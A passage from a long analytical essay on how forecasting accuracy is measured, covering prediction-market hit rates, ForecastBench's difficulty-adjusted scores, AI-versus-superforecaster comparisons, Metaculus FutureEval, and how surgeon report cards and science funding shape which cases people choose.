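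McCullough tried to deal with this by leaving out markets with probabilities above 90% or below 10%, according to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Achieves 94% Accuracy in Predicting Events, New Research Finds*. But if prices are calibrated and no favourite is above 90%, favourites should win no more than 90% of the time. Either the prices were much too cautious, or he applied the filter to prices at another time. The second seems more likely, since he found that traders typically misjudged probabilities by only a point or two. In that case, a market could have passed the filter early on, reached 99% by the four-hour mark and still counted as a success.

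*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) has better data, from an analysis of 353 million trades on the two exchanges. Only 38% of the Kalshi markets resolved Yes, so somebody who always said No would have been right 62% of the time, and 76% of the time on weather. Exchanges often have a separate contract for each possible outcome, which can raise a hit rate further. If an election has twenty candidates and the market's strong favourite loses to an outsider, the market is wrong about two contracts and right about the other eighteen, which gives it a hit rate of 90%.

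The mix of subjects also matters. Cryptocurrency prices account for 36% of the Kalshi markets in Le's data, sport for 26% and politics for only 3%. An average over all markets is therefore weak evidence about elections, which are probably what most people have in mind when they hear that prediction markets are accurate.

Le removed trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents before measuring calibration. He kept 58.7 million of 64.7 million trades on Kalshi and 135.6 million of 288.7 million on Polymarket. He also filtered trades on other criteria, so at most 9% of Kalshi trades and 53% of Polymarket trades were at those extreme prices.

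For the trades that remained, he estimated how far prices needed stretching or shrinking to match what happened. Leaving aside a constant that corrects for a general bias towards Yes or No, his formula is

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

Prices are calibrated if *b* is 1 and too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. For political contracts a week before resolution, *b* was 1.83, which turns these odds into 4.7 and the probability into about 83%. In the last hour of weather markets, *b* was 0.69, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of only about 64%. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, but *b* was 1.74 more than a month ahead. Good calibration just before resolution is therefore weak evidence that earlier prices were calibrated.

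A track record can also look well calibrated because errors in different subjects cancel out. In another of Le's estimates, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. A mix of three political trades for every seven weather trades at that price would pay out 75% of the time and look perfectly calibrated, even though the prices were wrong in both subjects.

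Comparisons on the same questions are more informative. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares Polymarket and Kalshi with poll-based models on the same US races. Both exchanges had better Brier scores than the models in every state studied. Polymarket's scores ranged from 0.084 to 0.250 and Kalshi's from 0.094 to 0.281. The choice of state affected the score far more than the choice of exchange, and reporting only the easiest state would have cut either exchange's average by about half. On control of the House of Representatives, however, a bettor who followed the FiveThirtyEight model would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. State results in one election also tend to move together, so these races provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

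Gómez-Cram gives a similar comparison for company earnings. One day before the announcements, markets predicted 78% of outcomes correctly and Wall Street analysts 62%. These hit rates can be compared because both refer to the same announcements, though some of the gap may come from timing if the analysts made their forecasts earlier.

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets and found that Polymarket was 67% accurate, Kalshi 78% and PredictIt, a smaller exchange, 93%, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* The percentages alone can't show whether PredictIt had better prices or markets that were easier to predict.

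A single failure is even weaker evidence about a market's accuracy. In August 2026 a candidate lost an election in Wisconsin that Kalshi traders had given them a 95% chance of winning. Fortune (2026) quotes one of the company's founders as replying that "5% is not 0%". She was right, since one in twenty such favourites should lose. By the same reasoning, the markets' celebrated success in the 2024 presidential election is not much evidence either.

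### Questions written by outsiders

One remedy is to let somebody else write the questions, as IARPA did for the Good Judgment Project. One proposal for public forecasters is to turn the uncertainties in a newspaper's articles into questions with definite answers, then give forecasters a random sample. In November 2020, for instance, an article about Republican officials in Michigan would have led to the question of whether a state board would certify Joe Biden's victory. Forecasters could not add sure things to such a sample, and the questions would cover topics that readers care about.

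This would take a lot of work. Newspaper articles rarely contain precisely worded questions, so somebody would have to write them, decide what counts as a Yes and check the answers later. The question writers could also favour some forecasters, or make all of them look bad by choosing questions that nobody can predict, so organisers would still need a comparison forecast. Forecasters would also have to spend time on subjects they know nothing about, which makes a random sample a poor test of a specialist.

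Letting outsiders choose the questions has another drawback for futurists, because thinking of a prediction is part of the achievement. A commenter on Armstrong's results compared predictions to mathematical proofs, which are much easier to follow than to discover. If outsiders had written the questions in 1999, they might have left out Kurzweil's most original ideas, and he would have got no credit for them.

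Another commenter suggested an easier approach: let Kurzweil write his own predictions, and ask non-experts at the time which ones they agree with. One reader remembered doing something like this at school when *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out, marking in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. If a few hundred readers had written down probabilities, Kurzweil's score could now be compared with theirs on every prediction. Including easy predictions would have helped him little, because the readers would have got them right too.

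## ForecastBench: comparing AI and human forecasters on different questions

New AI systems appear every few weeks, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with people. A system released in 2026 can't take a test that people took in 2024, because it may already have information about the outcomes, and recruiting expert forecasters for every new system would cost a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Since 2025 it has corrected for the difficulty of the questions each forecaster answered.

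Every two weeks the institute publishes 500 yes-or-no questions, and teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. One asked whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over 30 days than the recent average. The other half are "market questions", which come from Metaculus, Polymarket, RAND's platform and Manifold, another forecasting site. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on the two halves.

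### Why the institute dropped raw Brier scores

In the original *ForecastBench* study (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), AI models answered 1,000 questions and people answered 200 sampled from them. The expert forecasters beat the best model on those 200. Plain Brier scores were good enough for this comparison, because everyone had answered the same questions.

But the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, while the institute kept adding models and questions. By October 2025 the leading AI model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, which had answered none of the superforecasters' questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the institute stopped using raw Brier scores because they don't work when forecasters answer different questions.

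Figures in Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, show how misleading such comparisons can be. Murphy tested his own AI system on questions from two ForecastBench rounds. xAI's Grok had entered only the first round, and a system called Foresight only the second. The table gives their results on market questions, using the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted in March 2026. The index equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

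| System | First round | Second round | All rounds entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system | 81.3 | 86.7 | 83.8 |
| Grok | 79.5 | not entered | 79.5 |
| Foresight | not entered | 81.0 | 81.0 |

In the last column, Murphy's system leads Grok by about 4 points and Foresight by about 3. On the questions they shared, its lead over Grok shrinks to about 2 points and its lead over Foresight grows to almost 6. The last column understates Grok's skill because Grok entered the harder round, and overstates Foresight's because Foresight entered the easier one.

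Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in performance to the difficulty of the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven AI models and attributes 85% of the variation to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% precisely, but a slightly easier set of questions could clearly outweigh a real difference between two good systems.

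### Subtracting a question's difficulty

The institute's replacement is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For each question it is

adjusted score = raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + mean difficulty of all questions.

Suppose a panel of people answers hard questions with an average difficulty of 0.18 and gets a raw score of 0.16. An AI model answers easy questions with an average difficulty of 0.07 and gets 0.08. Lower is better, and the model's raw score is half the panel's. If the mean difficulty of all questions is 0.12, the panel's adjusted score is 0.16 − 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.10 and the model's is 0.08 − 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.13, so the panel does better after adjustment. Adding the mean back makes the results look like ordinary Brier scores without changing the ranking.

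On market questions, difficulty is the market's Brier score on the day the forecasts are due. If the price is 70 cents and the event happens, the difficulty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The adjusted score is therefore a relative score, with the market as the crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the institute chose this measure because it wanted forecasters to rank above the market only if they outperformed it.

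Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats every score as a sum:

raw score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise.

Like item response models, this method estimates forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together. But in this one, a question that is 0.05 harder adds 0.05 to every forecaster's expected score.

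The statistical model can also compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions. Suppose superforecasters average 0.10 and an old AI model averages 0.14 on a set of 2024 questions. A year later, the old AI model averages 0.16 on new questions and a new AI model averages 0.13. The old AI model did 0.02 worse than before, so the new questions are treated as 0.02 harder. Subtracting 0.02 from the new AI model's score gives an estimate of 0.11 on the 2024 questions, just behind the superforecasters.

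This conclusion holds only if the old model was equally good in both years. If it did worse only because its knowledge was out of date, the new questions were no harder, and the new model is 0.03 behind instead of 0.01. ForecastBench limits this error by leaving models out of the difficulty calculation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, the date their training data end. But a comparison with 2024 then has to go through several models, each of which adds some error.

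The institute tested its method on simulated data for which it knew the correct ranking. According to Dominus, the rank correlation with that ranking (1 would be perfect) was 0.91 for adjusted scores, 0.81 for Peer scores, 0.78 for a skill score that measures improvement on a reference forecast, and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Peer scores probably did worse than adjusted scores because an AI system that competes against the strong entrants of 2026 gets a lower Peer score than an equally good one that faced the weaker entrants of 2024. Some simulations partly tested the method's main assumption by using questions whose difficulty for the market differed unusually much from their difficulty for the forecasters.

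On ForecastBench, an entry has to cover 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the institute fills any gaps with a forecast of 50%. Forecasters therefore can't expect to gain by skipping a question unless they distrust their own forecast. But teams can still choose which rounds to enter, and they can submit several systems. If a team enters ten equally good systems and advertises only the luckiest, that system's record will probably overstate its skill, much as it would if the team had picked favorable questions.

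### What copying the market price earns

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated these prices. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

Copying the market prices greatly improves a model's score. The institute runs its own simple AI models with and without the prices, and Dominus compared the results. Without prices, the models had a typical Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With prices, they reached 68.1. Copying the prices exactly would have given them a higher score still, 70.9 in August 2026. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that, so a market score of 70 is no evidence of forecasting skill.

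It is harder to tell which forecasters copy the market price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of that price. But a good forecaster might often agree with the market without copying it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained a forecast by saying the market's 36% seemed about right.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price forecasters were shown. *The Copier Line* describes the 442 as losing to the older price, but some of them may have improved slightly on it.

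The two entries that came closest to clearly beating the market were the superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the startup Cassi AI. They beat it by 0.017 and 0.022, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.004 before any correction. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) Dominus considers it fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard on largely the same results, and the best of several hundred entries will usually have had some luck.

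### Whether the adjustment is neutral

Subtracting the market's score removes the advantage of easy questions only if the market is as hard to beat on easy questions as on hard ones. Dominus checked this by sorting 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Relative to the market, the average entry did worst on these near-certain questions and best where the market was least certain. The difference between the two groups was 0.035, twice the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market.

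This makes sense for cautious forecasters. Someone who forecasts 85% when the market is correctly at 98% will on average score 0.13² = 0.017 worse than the market. A market at 50% is more likely to have left out relevant information. Someone who could choose questions under this score should therefore prefer uncertain ones, whereas Ben preferred near-certain ones because he wanted a good raw Brier average.

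Dominus also finds that when the market's Brier score rises by a given amount from one question to another, the average entry's score rises by only two thirds as much. This is weaker evidence, because caution alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 80% whenever the market price implies 90%. If the event happens, the scores are 0.04 for the forecaster and 0.01 for the market. If it doesn't, they are 0.64 and 0.81. The forecaster's score is 0.60 higher in the second case and the market's is 0.80 higher, though the question was equally hard in both.

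When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions, the superforecasters' lead over the market barely changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. They could have benefited from the flaw because they had answered relatively few near-certain questions, but strong forecasters do about equally well against the market on all kinds of questions. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or came close, the difference between near-certain and uncertain questions was only 0.013.

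Luck matters far more here because the superforecasters' lead rests on 57 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The correction also adjusts only for how certain the market was, and two questions priced at 60 cents can still differ in how much a good forecaster could improve on that price.

The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, and those 57 that had resolved may not be typical. For example, a question about landing on Mars by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues warn that in tests on past questions, an AI system could work out the answer to such a question just from knowing that it had already resolved. On ForecastBench the systems don't know which questions will resolve early, but the optimists that Metaculus worried about would still score better for a few years. Subtracting the market's score doesn't prevent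 this, because an optimist beats the market on every early Yes.

Readers can also misinterpret the published numbers because they include the mean difficulty of the whole pool. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder. Their forecasts were two years old, and their lead over the market had not changed. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the index back into Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's mean difficulty, the same two records would have scored about 0.060 and 0.080, making the AI's error only a third larger. The gap of 0.02 is meaningful, but the percentage depends on the pool's mean difficulty, which is arbitrary.

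Another, smaller flaw is that the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was, then corrected themselves when readers objected. On a single question the index depends on the absolute error, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by forecasting 100%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, and with only ten independent questions the best forecast is already very close to the honest one.

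### Parity with the superforecasters

In October 2025 the institute projected that AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably already had. Cassi's system performed best and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

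The institute used "parity" to mean that it could not rule out equal accuracy. The *p*-value for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Large *p*-values can result from equal skill or from too little data, and this comparison had little human data. The institute acknowledged that it depended on an extrapolation from 2024 that was becoming less reliable, and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

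Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that two-year-old results from people working mostly alone could not represent superforecasters, who normally work in teams and update their forecasts. In April, it had also complained that the superforecasters had faced many questions with very little time. These are fair objections to any claim that AI has overtaken the best human teams, but they don't explain how AI systems caught up with those same results, which were well ahead of every AI model's in 2024.

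Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions tested what its clients care about, since they included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It noted that the institute had not investigated whether the top systems were copying market prices. As evidence that they might be, it cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

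Good Judgment says its Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. A forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score, and Good Judgment chose the example itself. A full list of the decisions with both sets of forecasts would be much more convincing.

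The institute planned to recruit superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would let AI and human forecasters answer some of the same new questions. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) already treats the matter as settled for traditional forecasting questions, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people.

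### FutureEval: the same questions for everyone

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus gives AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions, so it does not need to adjust for difficulty. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. The organisers picked these 99 largely at random, so neither side could choose questions that suited it.

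Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It then compared the teams with a head-to-head score, which on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

using the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, which is about the difference between saying 79% and 80% for something that happens. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily have been luck. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20.

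The organisers picked the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. If they had used the 99 shared questions, they would have picked some bots that were lucky on those questions, which would have made the bot team look better than it was. They also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

The organisers added up scores instead of averaging them, to stop bots from ranking highly through luck on a few questions. Two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, both averaged about 18.3 points. Atlas answered 290 questions and came second, while Chestnut answered 228 and came fifth. Summing scores is a reasonable way to choose a team, since a bot that often fails to submit a forecast is less useful, but Atlas's higher rank doesn't mean that it forecast better.

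The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period but could use the latest news. These differences may partly cancel out.

The next tournament was even closer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In its July reply to the Forecasting Research Institute, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's finding that professionals won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That finding was out of date by September, when Wilson published the spring results as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

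FutureEval is better evidence than ForecastBench about how AI systems compare with current human experts, because it doesn't depend on a chain of older models. But it needs new human forecasts every season, and 99 questions are too few to detect small differences. Its questions also resolve within a few months, so it can't show who is better at forecasting events several years away.

### When forecasters may abstain

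Forecasters can sometimes be compared fairly even if they don't all answer every question. Murphy cites a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and colleagues as early evidence that language models with web search could approach human accuracy. That system did better relative to the human crowd when it could abstain, for instance by answering only when the crowd was uncertain.

This differs from Ben's skipping, because answering only uncertain questions would worsen a raw Brier average. The system benefits only when it is compared with the crowd, on questions where it can improve on the crowd's forecast.

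Abstention can also be useful to a client. Suppose a system answers a fifth of the questions and beats the crowd by 0.02 on those. A client who uses the system's forecasts where they exist and the crowd's everywhere else beats the crowd by 0.004 over the whole set. The client needs to know in advance when the system will answer, so the developers have to fix the rule for when it abstains before the questions resolve, and base that rule only on information available at the time. They also have to report how many questions the system answered and compare its forecasts with the crowd's on exactly those questions.

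A rule for selecting questions is much weaker evidence if somebody finds it after seeing the results. A researcher who divides the results by topic, date, question length and crowd forecast will probably find some group of questions on which the system beat the crowd, even if the system is no better overall. The researcher can check whether the advantage is real by applying the same rule to new questions.

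ForecastBench discourages skipping questions by filling in 50% for each missing forecast. If the market correctly gives an event 97%, a forecast of 50% has an expected score 0.22 worse than the market's. The institute could instead fill gaps with the market price that it shows to forecasters, so that skipping a question would mean accepting the market's forecast. That would suit systems that skip only the questions where they can't improve on the market. But a weak system could also match the market on most questions by skipping them, so the leaderboard would have to show how many questions each system had answered.

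## Heart surgeons and life scientists: how evaluation changed the work people chose

A forecaster who skips a question about a war doesn't affect the war, but when a surgeon turns down a patient to protect her own record, the patient may wait longer, go elsewhere or never have the operation. Researchers have measured such effects in heart surgery, after two US states published the death rates of surgeons' patients, and in the life sciences, where funders differ in how quickly they expect results.

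### Report cards for bypass surgery

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blockage in the heart's arteries. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from this operation, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Supporters expected these "report cards" to help patients find the best surgeons and give the others a reason to improve.

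A raw death rate penalizes surgeons who treat very sick people, so both states used risk adjustment, the medical counterpart of difficulty adjustment in forecasting. A formula estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded facts such as age and other illnesses. The sum of these chances is the number of deaths expected from an average surgeon with the same patients. For 50 patients with a 2% risk and 50 with a 6% risk, the expected number is four. Pennsylvania rates every surgeon with at least 30 bypass operations in the period, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*. The rating shows whether the surgeon's death rate was higher than expected, as expected or lower.

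### How surgeons can select despite risk adjustment

The formula can use only the information in a database, and a surgeon who examines the patient usually knows more. For example, a database may show that a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is.

Suppose the formula gives 200 patients a 4% risk each. The surgeon can see that 100 of them are robust, with a true risk of 2%, and that the other 100 are frail, with a true risk of 6%. If she operates on all 200, she can expect eight deaths, as the formula predicts. If she operates only on the robust patients, she can expect two deaths where the formula predicts four. Her expected death rate is then half the predicted rate, although she operates no better than before. Ben gained in much the same way by answering only near-certain questions, but the surgeon can gain even when her results are corrected for difficulty.

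A formula can also be wrong about the sickest patients as a group. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that if a formula understates these patients' risk, doctors who treat them will look worse than they are and be anxious to avoid them. The paper cites a British analysis that found EuroSCORE II, a widely used formula for heart surgery, poorly calibrated for emergency operations.

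In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if they had no information beyond what the formula uses. One is luck. The variance of an outcome with probability *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), the same expression as the unavoidable part of the Brier score. It is 0.16 for a patient with a 20% risk of dying and 0.02 for one with a 2% risk, so a single high-risk patient adds about as much variance to a surgeon's record as eight low-risk ones. Surgeons often perform few enough operations for this to matter. An average surgeon who performs 30 operations with a 3% risk each has a 6% chance of losing three or more patients, over three times the expected number. A bad ranking can ruin a surgeon's reputation, and an unlucky year does more harm than a lucky year does good.

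The other reason applies to weak surgeons, who may do nearly as well as anyone on healthy patients. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 5% of sick ones, and a weak surgeon loses 1.5% and 12%. If both operate only on healthy patients, it would take thousands of operations to tell them apart.

### What happened to the patients

A study of people who had bypass surgery can't easily detect this kind of selection, because it leaves out the patients surgeons turned down. Dranove and his colleagues therefore also studied people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit, and many of these patients later become candidates for a bypass.

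The researchers used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, for about 1.8 million heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994. They measured how treatment and health changed in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began, then subtracted the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends such as better drugs. They used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year to measure how ill the patient had been beforehand.

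Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. It rose by 0.1% in all other states combined and fell by 1.6% in the neighbouring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8% to 9% everywhere. Bypass patients in the two states were therefore getting healthier compared with those elsewhere, even though older people with heart disease in general were not. After controlling for hospital characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the report cards made bypass patients 4% to 5% less ill on average.

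They also compared heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year with those who had not. The table gives the estimated effects of the report cards within a year of the heart attack, in percentage points. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to influence surgeons.

| | Not in hospital the year before | In hospital the year before |
|---|---|---|
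| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

All the extra bypass operations went to the healthier group, which gained little from them. The sicker group did clearly worse. Its readmission rate for heart failure rose by 2.1 points, a large increase relative to its usual rate of 9.4%. (The paper's text gives 2.3 points, which is the gap between the two groups.) Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, which use a balloon to widen a blocked artery from inside, although the report cards did not cover that procedure. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The 0.8-point increase among sicker patients was statistically significant, but the other three estimates were not.

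Some of the change was probably good for patients. At teaching hospitals, bypass patients were about as ill as before, while at other hospitals they were 11% to 19% less ill. Dranove and his colleagues take this as a sign that sick people were moving to better hospitals, where they had the most to gain. The researchers still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

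The study's main weakness is that only two states had these report cards, so anything else that changed in New York or Pennsylvania at about the same time could look like an effect of the report cards. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the three neighbouring states for comparison. In that analysis, bypass surgery rose by 1.0 point in the healthier group and fell by 1.0 point in the sicker one. The harm to sicker patients remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer significant.

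### Studies that found better surgery

Other researchers considered the report cards a success. In the best-known study, Hannan and colleagues found that New York's risk-adjusted death rate from bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) notes that good, average and poor performers all improved.

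Peterson, DeLong and colleagues looked for signs that patients were losing access to surgery in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998). If New York's surgeons were turning people away, more residents should have gone to other states for the operation. The share of those aged 65 or over who did so fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Older heart attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide, even though patients' recorded risk before surgery was rising.

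The findings on access are compatible with surgeons selecting healthier patients. Dranove and his colleagues also found that more heart attack patients had bypasses, but only in the healthier group, and an average over all patients would not show this. When they applied the earlier method to their own bypass patients, they too found mortality about one percentage point lower over a year, which they attribute to surgeons operating on healthier people.

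That explanation probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Patients' illness, measured by their earlier hospital spending, fell by 4% to 5%, which seems too little to explain all of it, although spending is a crude measure and may miss most of what surgeons noticed. The rise in recorded risk is also hard to interpret, because hospitals that know about risk adjustment have a reason to record illnesses more thoroughly. Peterson and colleagues' data also end in 1992, when New York had only just started to publish figures for individual surgeons. Quite possibly, surgery got better for the patients who had it but became harder to get for some of the sickest.

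Surgeons have reported avoiding risky patients. Dranove and his colleagues cite a 1996 survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a New York survey that asked surgeons to compare two patients with the same high risk. One needed a bypass, and the other needed emergency repair of a torn aorta, for which the state published no figures. Two thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than records of treatment, but this comparison holds the risk to the patient constant while changing whether the result becomes public.

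Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting has modestly improved outcomes, and that avoiding high-risk patients is its most consistently documented side effect. Their narrative review did not formally assess each study's quality, so it can't establish how large either effect is.

Some states have since stopped counting patients who have cardiogenic shock after a heart attack, meaning their hearts are failing to pump enough blood. Doctors there became less reluctant to treat risky patients, but the published figures no longer show how well the excluded patients fare.

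Report cards in California and Wisconsin covered everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given operation. A hospital can't improve this kind of figure by refusing to operate, because the patient still counts. Dranove and his colleagues found no robust sign of selection in those two states, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two states used cruder data and California's report cards began in the last year of the study. But the people being evaluated did not choose which cases counted, just as forecasters in IARPA's tournament could not fill it with easy questions because they did not choose the questions.

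### Scientists who had time to fail

Most academic biomedical researchers in the United States depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its standard grant, the R01, pays for a proposed project over a few years, after which the scientist must compete for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds selected researchers for longer, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this contrast to study whether the institute's approach leads scientists to take more risks.

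The institute picks outstanding people, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers compared 73 scientists it appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance that the institute would have appointed a similar scientist, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled its appointees. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the appointments.

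The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, after adjustment for the papers' age. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

The 35% increase in flops is only weak evidence that the scientists took more risks. If the institute had merely spotted scientists who were about to become more successful, we would expect more hits and fewer flops, so an increase in both suggests bolder choices. But the scientists also published 39% more papers, which would produce about that many extra flops even if the work were no riskier. The flop rate per paper hardly changed, while the rate of top papers rose by about 40%. This is still a little surprising if the scientists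 had just become better at choosing projects, since we would then expect the flop rate to fall.

The study also doesn't show which part of the institute's approach mattered, because the investigators had longer funding, more freedom, generous budgets and a prestigious title all at once. The institute may also have noticed promise that didn't yet show in publications, just as a surgeon notices frailty that isn't in the database. The investigators were among the best young biologists in the country, so the same freedom might do less for average scientists.

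### Why rewarding results discourages risk

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers a reason why scientists don't reward each other more for attempting bold projects, even if those projects are valuable and reviewers aren't timid. Committees that decide on jobs and prizes can see what a scientist has published, but they can't see how hard the scientist worked or how risky the projects were.

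This makes it hard to tell why a scientist failed. Suppose a third of scientists work hard on safe projects that fail 10% of the time, a third work hard on bold ones that fail 50% of the time, and a third do nothing and always fail. Idle scientists will then account for 62% of the failures and bold ones for 31%. A committee that tries to encourage bold projects by compensating scientists who fail will therefore give most of the compensation to idle ones.

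In the model, each scientist privately chooses an effort *e* and a risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The risk is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even with full effort. Effort is unpleasant, but risky projects are no more work than safe ones. In the simplest numerical example, a project succeeds with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and a successful project has an average value of *r*, so riskier projects produce better discoveries when they work. Average output is therefore

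*er*(1 − *r*),

which is highest, at 0.25, when scientists make full effort and take projects with an even chance of failure.

A scientist's payoff is the square root of their reward minus 0.1*e*². The square root means each extra unit of reward matters less than the one before, so scientists dislike risking their livelihoods. Total rewards equal total output because the model assumes the public supports science in proportion to what it gets from it.

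If everyone could see effort and risk, the community could simply pay 0.25 to each scientist who worked fully on a project with the right amount of risk, whether or not it succeeded. Equal pay would also work if only effort were visible, because scientists with a guaranteed reward would have no reason to avoid risk.

When effort is hidden, equal rewards give nobody a reason to work, so the community has to reward success more than failure. But a fixed prize for every publication would lead scientists to choose the safest project, since it gives them the best chance of winning the prize. Larger rewards for better discoveries make scientists somewhat more willing to take risks. If rewards were proportional to a discovery's value, a scientist in this example would choose a 33% risk of failure, well below 50%. Raising that to 50% requires rewards that rise more steeply, which leaves people whose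 projects fail with very little.

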